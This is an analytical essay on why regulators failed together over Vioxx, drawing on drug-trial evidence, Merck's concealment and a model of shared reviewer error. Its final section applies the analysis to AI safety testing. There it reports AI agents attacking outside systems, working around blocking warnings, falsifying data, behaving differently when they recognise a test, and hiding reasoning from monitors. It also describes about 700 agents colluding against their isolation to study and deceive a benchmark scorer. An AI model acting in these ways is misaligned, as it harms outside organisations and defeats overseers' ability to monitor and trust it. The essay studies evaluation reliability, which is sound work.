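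This reasoning also weakened the theory that had first raised concern about Vioxx. If the danger comes from an imbalance between prostacyclin and thromboxane, low-dose aspirin, which lowers thromboxane, should remove the danger. Jenkins and Seligman noted that aspirin had not removed it in several studies.

They recommended a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American label, for every prescription NSAID. They also recommended that Pfizer withdraw valdecoxib, mainly because it could cause severe skin reactions. The FDA had received seven reports of deaths from these reactions. Their case for a class effect had an obvious weakness, since most older NSAIDs had never been tested in a long placebo-controlled trial. But a warning limited to COX-2 inhibitors would have encouraged patients to switch to drugs that might be no safer.

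Rofecoxib was the only COX-2 inhibitor shown to cause fewer serious stomach bleeds than an older NSAID. Merck never put it back on sale, although the officials had not ruled out its return. They wanted another advisory meeting first, because some advisers feared that it raised blood pressure and caused heart failure more often than similar drugs.

### Naproxen and the other painkillers since 2005

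In 2005 European regulators went further than the Americans in one respect, telling doctors not to prescribe any COX-2 inhibitor to patients with coronary heart disease or a previous stroke. Their 2003 review had advised only caution for these patients.

The largest body of evidence came in 2013 from the Coxib and traditional NSAID Trialists' Collaboration, an international group based in Oxford. The group combined 280 trials of NSAIDs against placebo, with about 124,000 patients, and 474 trials comparing one NSAID with another. The main outcome was a major vascular event, meaning a heart attack, a stroke or a death from vascular disease. These are the results at high daily doses, compared with placebo.

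| Drug | Major vascular events | Serious stomach complications |
|---|---|---|
| COX-2 inhibitors | 1.37 (1.14–1.66) | 1.81 |
| Diclofenac | 1.41 (1.12–1.78) | 1.89 |
| Ibuprofen | 1.44 (0.89–2.33) | 3.97 |
| Naproxen | 0.93 (0.69–1.27) | 4.22 |

The FDA officials had been largely right about diclofenac, which was as dangerous to the heart as the COX-2 inhibitors. Ibuprofen probably was too, although the confidence interval is wide. If 1,000 people took a COX-2 inhibitor or diclofenac for a year, about three more of them would have a major vascular event than if they had taken a placebo, and one of those three would die.

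Naproxen appeared to neither raise nor lower the risk of major vascular events. The confidence interval is consistent with it preventing up to 31% of them, so Merck may have been right that it protected some patients in VIGOR. But it can't have prevented anywhere near the 80% of heart attacks that the company's explanation required. Naproxen also caused the most stomach complications, so a patient with a healthy heart and a history of ulcers could still reasonably prefer a COX-2 inhibitor.

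In February 2014, FDA advisers voted 16 to 9 that the evidence did not establish that naproxen was safer for the heart. In July 2015 the agency strengthened its warning on all NSAIDs other than aspirin, telling patients that the risk of heart attack or stroke can begin in the first weeks of use and may rise with the dose.

Celecoxib stayed on the market, and the FDA had asked for a long trial comparing it with older NSAIDs. Nissen, the cardiologist who had questioned VIGOR's results in 2001, led the trial, PRECISION, which enrolled 24,081 arthritis patients at raised risk of heart disease. In 2016 he and his colleagues reported that 2.3% of patients on celecoxib, 2.5% on naproxen and 2.7% on ibuprofen had died of cardiovascular causes or had a heart attack or stroke. Celecoxib was therefore no worse than the others at the moderate doses most patients took. But more than two-thirds of the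 patients stopped taking their assigned drug, which would tend to make any difference look smaller. Like VIGOR, PRECISION had no placebo group.

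## Why several reviewers failed together

There are four main explanations for why no agency that knew about VIGOR took rofecoxib off the market before Merck did. The agencies may have relied on the same inadequate evidence. Merck may have hidden what it knew. The agencies may have been too weak, or too friendly with the industry, to act. Or the evidence may have been so ambiguous that it was reasonable to wait. A simple model of when a unanimous failure would be surprising helps in judging these explanations.

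### The arithmetic of shared evidence

Suppose that a drug carries a serious risk and that $n$ agencies review it. With probability $h$, the evidence they share hides the risk, and they all miss it. Otherwise, each agency misses it with probability $m$, independently of the others. The probability that they all miss it is

$$P=h+(1-h)\,m^n.$$

Nobody knows the true values for drug reviews, so this example uses $h=0.2$ and $m=0.3$. A single agency then misses the risk 44% of the time, since $0.2+0.8\times0.3=0.44$. The table compares such agencies with others that also miss 44% of risks but share no cause of error.

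| Number of agencies | All miss it, with shared evidence | All miss it, if fully independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.085 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.0003 |

When agencies share the same evidence, adding a second and third halves the chance that every agency misses the risk, and adding seven more hardly changes it. More reviewers can never bring that chance below $h$, so better evidence helps more than extra reviewers. If $h$ were 0.1, two agencies would both miss the risk 18% of the time, which is less often than ten agencies would all miss it with $h$ at 0.2.

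With the same numbers, if five agencies have all missed a risk, the probability that their shared evidence hid it is $0.2/0.202$, or 99%. Even if shared evidence hid only one risk in 100, the probability would be about 80%. A unanimous failure is therefore a good reason to suspect a common cause, but that cause isn't necessarily the evidence. Agencies with good evidence would also fail together if they all believed the same wrong theory or all demanded too much proof.

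Evidence seldom hides a risk completely. Let $M$ be the probability that an agency misses a particular risk, which varies from drug to drug. The chance that $n$ agencies all miss a risk is the average of $M^n$, which is never smaller than $(\text{average of } M)^n$. Suppose a fifth of risks are visible but hard to interpret, and each agency misses these 90% of the time and the others 30% of the time. Five agencies would all miss 12% of risks. If every risk instead had the average miss rate, 42%, they would all miss about 1%. Extra agencies help with the hard cases, but slowly, since ten would still all miss 7% of risks.

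### Programs that failed on the same tests

Software engineers have tested the assumption of independence directly. In *N-version programming*, several people write the same program separately, and the computer accepts the answer most versions give. The method's advocates assumed that the versions would fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked students at two American universities to write a program that would decide from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. The researchers ran the 27 programs on a million random test cases and checked the answers against a reference program.

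The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst got 99% of the cases right. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, we would expect only about 127 such tests, given each program's failure rate. On two of the tests, eight of the 27 programs failed.

About half of the faults affected more than one program, and programs from different universities failed on the same tests. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer missed one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make the same mistakes there. They did not blame the specification, which they had corrected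 after an earlier experiment.

They also warned that the result came from one short program and might not apply to others. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that small differences in the programmers' working environment would do little to prevent shared failures. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued that no experiment can establish that separate versions fail independently when the software must be extremely reliable.

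Drug reviewers in different countries have similar training and follow similar guidelines, so they are likely to find the same questions hard. But they can also read each other's work and change their minds. The FDA put its reviews of VIGOR on its website, where other agencies could read that Targum doubted the naproxen explanation.

The political scientist Scott Sagan studied a different kind of redundancy, the extra guards that many Americans wanted at nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he argued that more guards might make the sites less secure. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, lists Sagan's three reasons. In a common-mode error, one fault defeats several protections at once. In social shirking, guards relax because they expect others to catch an intruder. In overcompensation, people take more risks because they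 feel protected. Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation supported two of the three ideas, including common-mode error, but a simulation can only show that an effect follows from its assumptions.

Shirking could have happened in Europe, where countries that licensed rofecoxib later could leave most of the work to the British. The British do not seem to have left it to the Americans. Deer reports in *Brian Deer on Vioxx* that Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines approved the drug nine days after the FDA's advisers met in April 1999, about three weeks before the FDA's own approval. He also reports that Langman, a British consultant to Merck, sat with the company's delegation at the American meeting and spoke about deaths from older NSAIDs in Britain. The two countries made separate decisions, but Merck supplied the trials to both.

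Overcompensation is more plausible among doctors and patients than among regulators. Grassley told the Senate Finance Committee that people treat FDA approval as a "Good Housekeeping Seal of Approval", a product endorsement from an American magazine. A patient who thinks several governments have checked a painkiller has less reason to ask about its risks.

### What the FDA held and what only Merck held

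The table sets out what was in the FDA's files and what only Merck knew. It covers the FDA because other agencies have published much less. Much of the last column comes from Prospect's *How Merck made a killing* (2008), an account based on documents that Merck had to hand over in lawsuits. The entry for December 1999 is an allegation by David Egilman and his colleague Presler, who had both worked for people suing the company. They made it in a published letter responding to the *BMJ* article *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (2007).

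| Date | What the FDA held | What only Merck held |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 to May 1999 | Merck's early trials and the urine data on prostacyclin | Its discussions with the outside researchers about how to word their conclusion |
| December 1999 | No VIGOR results | A request from VIGOR's safety board to analyse heart events; a shortened list of diagnoses for the outside panels to judge |
| March to June 2000 | VIGOR's first results in March, full submission on 29 June | An email in which its chief scientist accepted that the heart risk was real |
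| November 2000 | VIGOR with all 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib | A Merck scientist's opinion that a death in the ADVANTAGE trial was probably a heart attack |
| April to July 2001 | An on-treatment count of deaths in the Alzheimer's trials, 29 against 17 (July) | An intention-to-treat count, 34 against 12 (April) |
| July 2001 | A safety update without the heart results of Protocol 906 | Those results, with eight minor heart problems on rofecoxib and two on celecoxib |
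| June 2003 to early 2004 | Final data from the Alzheimer's trials, some months after Merck had them | The same data, from mid-2003 |
| September 2004 | Word of APPROVe's results on 27 September | The decision to stop APPROVe, from 23 September |

### The same evidence, before and after VIGOR

Shared evidence explains the 1999 approvals well, since any additional agency would have reviewed the same trials with the same gaps. Merck's placebo groups were too small for an agency to distinguish even a doubled risk of heart attack from chance. Egilman and Presler also point out that Merck did not record patients' heart traces (ECGs) at the end of the early trials. An ECG can reveal a heart attack that the patient never noticed.

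But a reviewer can recognise that evidence is missing without knowing what it would show. The FDA's medical officer did so in 1999 when he asked for a larger database. Egilman and Presler quote another FDA review from that year, which concluded that the osteoarthritis trials could not show whether the raised blood pressure and swelling at 50 mg would lead to serious illness. Any agency could also have compared the trial participants with its own country's patients. Whitstock and colleagues found that 68.8% of older patients on arthritis drugs in Western Australia in 2000 were also taking drugs for heart disease. The agencies could therefore see from the file that the size of the risk was uncertain, and they chose to approve the drug anyway.

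From 2000 the agencies knew about the heart attacks in VIGOR, but they all had the same trial, which lacked a placebo group, and the same explanation from Merck, that naproxen had protected patients' hearts rather than Vioxx harming them. The British and Australian regulators largely accepted that explanation and the FDA did not, yet all three issued warnings and kept the drug on sale.

Shared evidence does not fully explain why the agencies failed together. NICE and the Therapeutics Initiative, which did not need proof of harm before advising restraint, also relied on VIGOR but reached stricter conclusions from much the same trials. The Tennessee study of 2002 gave the agencies evidence from outside Merck, but none of them withdrew the drug because of it.

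The agencies therefore seem to have used the same standard of proof for withdrawing a drug, as well as the same trials. VIGOR could not meet that standard, no matter how many agencies reviewed it. This resembles the hard cases in the model, where a risk is visible but each agency has a 90% chance of failing to act on it. Adding an agency with a different standard would have reduced the chance that all the agencies would fail more than adding another with the same standard.

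### Did Merck hide the risk?

Krumholz, Hines and colleagues made one of the strongest cases against Merck in *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (2007). They wrote that some of Merck's scientists had worried about the drug's effect on the heart since early in its development, and they accused the company of obscuring the risk. They had read Merck's internal documents while working for people who were suing the company.

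Ted Mayer, a lawyer for Merck, replied in a letter to the *BMJ* that Krumholz and his assistants would receive about $300,000 for their work on the lawsuits. He compared their article to an opposing lawyer's opening statement, and disclosed that Merck was paying him. Because both sides had a financial interest, the documents they cite are better evidence than their conclusions.

The first disagreement was about the urine study that had suggested a danger in 1998. Mayer said that Merck had included it in the application and that a journal had published it before the approval. Egilman and Presler answered that Merck had left out the outside researchers' conclusion that the results implied COX-2 played a major role in making prostacyclin in blood vessels. *Prospect* adds that the lead researcher, Garret FitzGerald, had to resist requests from Merck to tone this down. These statements can all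 be true, but a pharmacologist at any agency could have drawn the same conclusion from the data, so the omission probably made little difference.

The allegation about December 1999 is more serious. Egilman and Presler wrote that VIGOR's safety board told Merck to analyse heart events, and that a week later the company removed 21 diagnoses, including heart failure and some ECG changes, from the list its outside panels were to judge. Merck allegedly backdated the change to 3 October, nearly three months earlier. One can defend leaving heart failure off a list of clots, but not backdating the decision. Even with the shortened list, VIGOR showed a large and statistically significant excess of thrombotic events, so the change did not hide the main result from regulators.

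Merck's emails show that its scientists were more worried than its public statements suggested. In March 2000 its chief scientist, Edward Scolnick, wrote that the heart events were "clearly there", called this a "shame", and attributed them to the drug's mechanism, as colleagues had feared, according to Prospect. That same month, Merck publicly offered the naproxen explanation. Scolnick may have changed his mind when the early Alzheimer's results looked reassuring, but doctors would surely have wanted to know his first opinion. Regulators needed it less, because they soon had the data behind it.

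Some of the other hidden evidence was weaker than it sounds. Protocol 906 compared rofecoxib with celecoxib in 450 patients, and eight of the ten heart problems occurred in those taking rofecoxib. A Merck scientist called the results "very serious" and proposed keeping them "VERY TIGHT". If the two groups were the same size, chance alone would put at least eight of the ten on rofecoxib about one time in 18. Merck should have given these results to the FDA, which had just asked for an update, but they would not have been conclusive.

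In the 12-week ADVANTAGE trial, a 73-year-old woman on rofecoxib died after telling her son that she had chest pain. A Merck scientist thought a heart attack was the most likely cause, but his superior wrote that he would "prefer unknown cause of death so that we don't raise concerns". Merck told *Prospect* that the concern was having to explain why it had not immediately called the death a heart attack. The FDA's reviewer, Villalba, also suspected a heart attack, without having seen Merck's emails.

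*Prospect* repeats a claim by doctors who testified against Merck that one more heart death would have made the difference between the two drugs in the ADVANTAGE trial statistically significant. That can't be right if they meant deaths alone. There would have been four deaths on rofecoxib and none on naproxen. With groups of similar size, all four would occur on rofecoxib by chance about one time in 16, which is more often than the usual cutoff of one in 20.

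Doctors who relied on journals were worse off than the FDA. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an article on ghostwriting in medicine, reports that the published paper on the ADVANTAGE trial left out some deaths. It quotes that paper's first author, Jeffrey Lisse, as saying that Merck designed, paid for and ran the trial, wrote the first draft and then sent it to him for editing. Outside bodies that used published papers to advise doctors could therefore depend on Merck even more than regulators did.

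The intention-to-treat count of deaths in the Alzheimer's trials is the best evidence that concealment mattered, because neither naproxen nor chance could easily explain the result. Merck had this count while the FDA was still deciding what the label should say about VIGOR. With both analyses, the FDA would have had a much stronger reason to demand a trial or a more prominent warning, though it might still have kept the drug on sale.

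When one company supplies the evidence to every agency, anything it withholds is likely to be missing from all their files. Concealment raises $h$ in the model, so it fits the shared-evidence explanation. But concealment can't explain most of the failure. In 1999 Merck did not yet have the trials that would have revealed the risk, and from mid-2000 the FDA had the full VIGOR results and still left the drug on sale for four years.

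### Merck's own investigation

After the withdrawal, a committee of six outside Merck directors hired John Martin, a former federal judge, to investigate the company's conduct. His team at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton interviewed 115 people over 20 months and charged about $21 million. Insurance Journal's *Merck Audit Claims Vioxx Execs Acted Responsibly* (2006) quotes the team's conclusion that management "acted with integrity" and had legitimate reasons for its decisions, given what it knew at the time. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*, the team also rejected claims that Merck had skipped necessary tests or that its scientists had ignored signs of heart attacks.

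Martin did find fault below Merck's leadership. FDAnews mentions this criticism in its headline, *Vioxx Report Clears Merck of Ignoring Risks, but Slams "Poor Judgment"*, and Pharmaceutical Executive's *Merck Did Nothing Wrong, Martin Report Says* observes that blaming the sales team cleared the company's leaders.

The investigators had far better access than any outsider, but Merck paid for their work. Jay Gould, a securities lawyer, told the *Los Angeles Times* that no law firm would have done otherwise, because "We're not paid to be impartial." Claims Journal (2006) reports that nobody directly asked the team's members whether they had conflicts of interest with Merck. William Bowen, who chaired the directors' committee, responded to such doubts by saying that Martin had produced unfavourable findings in an earlier corporate investigation they worked on together.

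The report's narrow question is a bigger limitation. Bowen said the board mainly wanted to know whether senior people had knowingly and wrongly put patients at risk. Executives who sincerely believed the naproxen explanation could pass that test even if they had given regulators too little information. The Martin Report is therefore some evidence against a plot at the top of the company, but it doesn't show that the FDA received everything it needed.

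### What the courts decided

The first jury to hear a Vioxx case, in Texas in 2005, awarded $253 million to the widow of Robert Ernst, who had taken the drug for eight months. A Texas appeal court threw out the verdict in 2008 because she had not proved that a clot caused by Vioxx killed him. By *Prospect*'s count, Merck won 12 of the next 17 jury trials. Mayer cited Merck's record in court as a reason to doubt Krumholz's account.

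Merck's victories in court are weak evidence about whether Vioxx was dangerous, because a jury can accept that Vioxx causes heart attacks and still find that a particular patient has not proved that it caused theirs. The juries that found against Merck considered whether it had warned doctors properly, but none of them had to decide whether the FDA should have removed the drug.

In November 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American claims, without admitting fault. *Prospect* expected about 50,000 claimants to share the money, an average of $97,000 each, or about $65,000 after the lawyers took a third. Some analysts had predicted that Vioxx would cost the company $30 billion. A settlement reflects what each side expects from further trials, so this one didn't establish whether Merck had hidden the risk.

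In November 2011 Merck agreed to plead guilty to a federal misdemeanour and to pay $950 million, including a criminal fine of about $322 million. The only criminal conviction was for promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA approved that use in 2002. The rest of the money settled civil claims, including one that Merck's representatives had made misleading statements about the drug's effects on the heart. Merck did not admit those claims, and the government accepted that there was no basis for finding that senior management took part in the crime.

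In an Australian class action, a federal judge ruled in 2010 for Graeme Peterson, who had suffered a heart attack while taking Vioxx. The judge found that the drug was not fit for its purpose and ordered Merck's Australian company to pay Peterson about A$287,000, but rejected the claim that the company had been negligent. An appeal court reversed the award in 2011 because Peterson had other risk factors and could not show that Vioxx had caused his heart attack. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in 2012. The courts did not clear the drug or examine whether Australia's regulator should have acted sooner.

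### Were the agencies too weak or too friendly?

A senator at the 2004 hearing summarised Graham's testimony as saying that the FDA could not protect America against another Vioxx and saw the drug industry as its client. Grassley called the FDA's relationship with the industry "far too cozy". He objected that the office that monitored drugs after approval was subordinate to the office that had approved them, so officials who admitted a drug was dangerous might have to admit their own mistake, and he suggested an independent office of drug safety. In Britain, the chairman of the MHRA told the House of Commons Health Committee that trust was integral to effective regulation. The MPs replied that trust might make the process less strict.

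The FDA's weak powers over labels and trials account for some of the delay in the United States, but they are a poor explanation for a failure in several countries. European regulators could restrict or suspend a licence on safety grounds, and they restricted the other COX-2 inhibitors within months of Vioxx's withdrawal, so they evidently could act once they were convinced. Yet they had earlier taken longer than the FDA to finish reviewing VIGOR and similar evidence.

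Incentives are harder to rule out, because the agencies shared many of them. All had approved rofecoxib and depended on companies for trials. A regulator that withdraws a useful drug also faces complaints from patients who relied on it, while nobody can identify the patients whose heart attacks the withdrawal prevented. The FDA's later decisions fit this explanation. It approved new uses for rofecoxib in 2002 and 2004, including migraine, without first requiring a trial of heart risk. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* says that scientists had urged the FDA to request more safety testing, but that it required only precautions on the label.

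Officials who honestly thought the risk was small could have made the same decisions. To show that incentives mattered, we would need to compare them with a regulator that had the same evidence and standard of proof but no approval of its own to defend. NICE and the Therapeutics Initiative had no approval to defend, but they also used a lower standard of proof, so either difference could explain their caution.

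### Was it reasonable to wait?

Merck defended its record in its 2005 *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* by noting that its trials before APPROVe had shown no discernible difference in heart risk between Vioxx and placebo. Heinley (2006), a Merck employee, called any suggestion of improper conduct "simply false" in *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*. Kravitz (2006) answered in *Author's Reply* that he had not accused Merck of wrongdoing. He granted that people could disagree about the early signals, but thought a two-year ban on advertising new drugs to the public would have allowed time to learn more about the risks before millions of people took Vioxx.

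The rheumatologist Maarten Boers went further in the *BMJ*'s letters, arguing that even the final evidence did not justify the withdrawal. He wrote that people in APPROVe did not need a painkiller, whereas people with arthritis would probably take another NSAID if they could not get rofecoxib. He had advised Pfizer and Novartis, but later evidence partly supports him, since high-dose diclofenac turned out to be about as bad for the heart as the COX-2 inhibitors. His view that the risk was mostly limited to doses above 25 mg is harder to accept, because APPROVe found it at 25 mg.

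By a rough calculation, withdrawing rofecoxib in 2001 might have prevented about 8,000 heart attacks and strokes a year among Americans. They took the drug for about 7.3 million patient-years in a little over five years, or nearly 1.4 million a year. The estimate assumes that rofecoxib caused six extra heart attacks and strokes per 1,000 patient-years, as VIGOR and APPROVe suggest. But VIGOR also found about eight fewer serious stomach events per 1,000 patient-years on rofecoxib than on naproxen. If every user had switched to naproxen, they might have had more than 10,000 extra serious stomach events a year. Heart attacks and strokes are generally worse, and doctors could have prescribed a stomach-protecting drug with the naproxen. Still, a regulator who was unsure whether rofecoxib harmed the heart had a respectable reason not to ban it.

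The same calculation makes waiting without a suitable trial much harder to defend. If an official in 2001 thought there was only a one-in-four chance that rofecoxib was this harmful, the expected harm was about 2,000 heart attacks and strokes a year in the United States alone. A one-year placebo trial of 5,600 people could have tested whether the drug was this harmful while patients kept taking it. The agencies could reasonably disagree about how to interpret VIGOR, but that disagreement was the reason to insist on such a trial.

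## What the case shows about safety evidence supplied by AI developers

Drug agencies that wanted a proper trial of Vioxx's heart risk depended on Merck to run one. Governments that oversee advanced AI similarly depend on developers, because the companies that build the most capable systems also run most of the safety tests on them. But testing an AI system costs far less than testing a painkiller, so outsiders have a better chance of producing their own evidence.

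The evidence comes from three main sources. When a developer releases a *model*, the trained program behind a chatbot or automated assistant, it usually publishes a system card, a long report on the tests it ran and the risks it found. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, document the results for the European Commission and report serious incidents. Government institutes and private evaluators test some models too, usually with access that the developer grants. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research, including a then-unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The institute found no confirmed sabotage.

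### Who tested GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. With the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI added safeguards and claimed that Astra was better behaved than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

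The table shows who ran some of the tests behind that claim. The outside testers were AISI, the security company Gray Swan, and Apollo Research, which looks for deception by AI models.

| Question | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does Astra obey harmful instructions planted in files and web pages? | Gray Swan | Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
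| Does it work around a warning that blocks its task? | OpenAI | 19% of runs, against 64% |
| Does it attack a forbidden target when a hacking task is too hard? | OpenAI | 0% of runs, against 55.4% |
| Does it attack outside targets in a simulated hacking task? | AISI | 60 of 499 runs, and 2 of 500 with clearer instructions |
| Does it take serious unauthorised actions in office coding work? | OpenAI | 34 flags in 54,218 tasks, against 73 |
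| Does it falsify data in a research task? | Apollo Research | 17 of 10,000 runs, against 36 of 100 |
| Can overseers monitor its reasoning? | OpenAI | Less well than with GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Does it have abilities that could help it evade monitoring? | AISI | Yes, more than GPT-5.6 Sol |

OpenAI ran most of the tests of Astra's behaviour and built much of the testing setup. For the office coding test, it took past tasks from its own staff, had each model continue from the same point, and used AI to simulate the software tools' responses. Its own monitoring system then flagged serious actions, such as deleting stored data without asking.

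Astra received 53% fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. By the approximation used earlier for trials, the interval around the ratio runs from about 0.3 to 0.7, so chance is a poor explanation. But the ratio depends on the monitor as well as the models. Let $b$ be how often a model does something serious and $d$ the share of those actions that the monitor catches. Ignoring false alarms,

$$\frac{34}{73}\approx0.47=\frac{b_{\text{Astra}}}{b_{\text{Sol}}}\times\frac{d_{\text{Astra}}}{d_{\text{Sol}}}.$$

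If the monitor catches misbehavior equally well in both models, Astra misbehaves about half as often as the other model. But if its catch rate for Astra is only 47% of its rate for the other model, the two misbehave equally often. VIGOR's ratio was ambiguous in the same way because the trial had no placebo group.

OpenAI's other results make the second explanation worth taking seriously. The company judged these actions from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and found that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information there. However, Astra never attacked the forbidden target in the hacking test. When OpenAI ordered it to attack such a target, a monitor with access to both its actions and its reasoning caught every successful attack. So some of the improvement is probably real, but the 53% figure can't show how much.

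OpenAI published these unfavourable findings itself, along with AISI's, whereas Merck left VIGOR off the card it gave its sales representatives. OpenAI also revised its health results on 22 September because it had set up a test wrongly, and added a warning that finding no failures doesn't establish that Astra is reliable elsewhere. These disclosures make OpenAI's card more useful, but outside readers still can't use it to find problems that nobody tested for.

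### Errors that several testers shared

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that developers across the industry used to compare their models. In February 2026 OpenAI reported on an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those, or about 82 problems (16% of the whole set), had flawed test cases that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores.

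Every developer that used SWE-bench Verified inherited both of its faults. The first made models look worse and the second made them look better, so the direction of the overall error is unclear. Running the same problems again would not have helped, because the test itself was wrong. Knight and Leveson's programmers, by contrast, failed together on hard cases although their specification was sound. SWE-bench Verified measures skill, not safety, but evaluators use such measures to judge what a model might be able to do.

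A flawed test can also cause harm. ExploitGym is an academic benchmark that tests whether *agents*, models working on their own with software tools, can exploit known flaws in programs. The ExploitGym team estimates that about 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the required way, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI, found that impossible tasks led OpenAI's agents to look for ways to cheat. They ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data.

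Several leading AI companies also use the same contractor, Irregular, to test their models' hacking skills. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which its models had reached real organisations' systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular that had left the test systems connected to the internet.

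In August Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had exploited a security flaw after Irregular accidentally gave it internet access. A spokesman for Irregular called this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed (Claims Journal, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, 2026). According to Willison (2026), Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May during a test that Irregular ran. ComplexDiscovery also links Irregular to a separate OpenAI incident, though the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in OpenAI's own tests.

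Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, so a company that reviewed 10,000 runs would have had only about a one-in-five chance of finding even one. Four companies that each hired Irregular therefore had less protection than four companies with separate test systems, because a fault in one company's separate system would not have affected another's results. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes Irregular as a start-up that top AI laboratories trust, and such trust can lead many customers to the same supplier.

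Irregular also said that Meta's incident involved no "sandbox escape". A sandbox is a closed computer environment meant to isolate a model. A model that uses an internet connection somebody left open shows less skill than one that breaks out, but it may still have ignored the limits of its task.

### Models that recognise a test

Merck used dummy pills to keep VIGOR's patients from knowing which drug they were taking, but AI testers have no reliable way to keep a model from recognising a test. If a model behaves better when a task looks like a test, a developer, a contractor and a government institute could all get the same falsely reassuring result.

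Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting and in 50.6% at the maximum. The older GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the first setting. Because of these mentions and the three-day testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

Suppose a model would misbehave in a fraction $p$ of situations, but detects a fraction $a$ of its tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will then measure a misbehaviour rate of $(1-a)p$. If $a$ is 0.5, they will see half the true rate, which is misleading but still enough to reveal a common problem. If $a$ is 0.99, a true rate of 10% will look like 0.1%, and running more tests will only give them a more precise estimate of the wrong rate.

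Apollo measured how often Astra wrote down its suspicion, so the real value of $a$ could be higher. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra sometimes completed an attack without writing any reasoning. But a model can also mention a test without changing its behaviour. OpenAI checked for this in its coding comparison by removing cases in which either model had mentioned being tested, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. That result is reassuring, though the check can't remove cases in which a model suspected a test but didn't write it down.

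Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. Astra often considered whether AISI's hacking tasks were simulated, and was sometimes right. If it attacked only when it correctly believed that no real system was at risk, AISI's results would be weaker evidence of how it behaves in the real world. But AISI noted that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before taking unauthorised actions. A model that can't reliably tell real systems from simulated ones might attack a real one, believing the attack to be harmless.

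### What AISI and METR added

AISI published a fuller account of its Astra tests on 28 September 2026, according to its listing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unauthorised attack on outside software in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 6.3% of the time, and GPT-5.5 never did. All the runs took place in simulation, and AISI had switched off OpenAI's filters for blocking dangerous hacking. The system card's figure of 60 in 499, or 12%, is much lower, presumably because it covers a different set of runs or counts them differently.

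On OpenAI's test, Astra made no attacks on forbidden targets and GPT-5.6 Sol made many. On AISI's test, Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can be correct, because the tests gave the models different opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI placed two forbidden services alongside a very hard task, while AISI simulated a task in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. AISI based its test on recent real incidents, so it could look for a kind of failure that OpenAI's test did not cover.

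AISI also tested a precaution that a developer or customer could use. When it stated more explicitly that the internet was out of bounds, the number of runs with an attack fell to 2 in 500, or 0.4%, with an interval from about 0.05% to 1.4%. At that rate, a million comparable tasks would still produce 4,000 attacks, although few ordinary tasks resemble these and OpenAI's filters would normally be on. AISI warned that its method starts from past incidents, so it can't be relied on to find entirely new kinds of failure.

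To investigate the Hugging Face attack, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August 2026. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. People had previously believed only one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

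According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark. METR also revised this explanation, concluding that they broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. This goes beyond the simple cheating of stealing solutions, because the agents were studying how to deceive the system that judged them.

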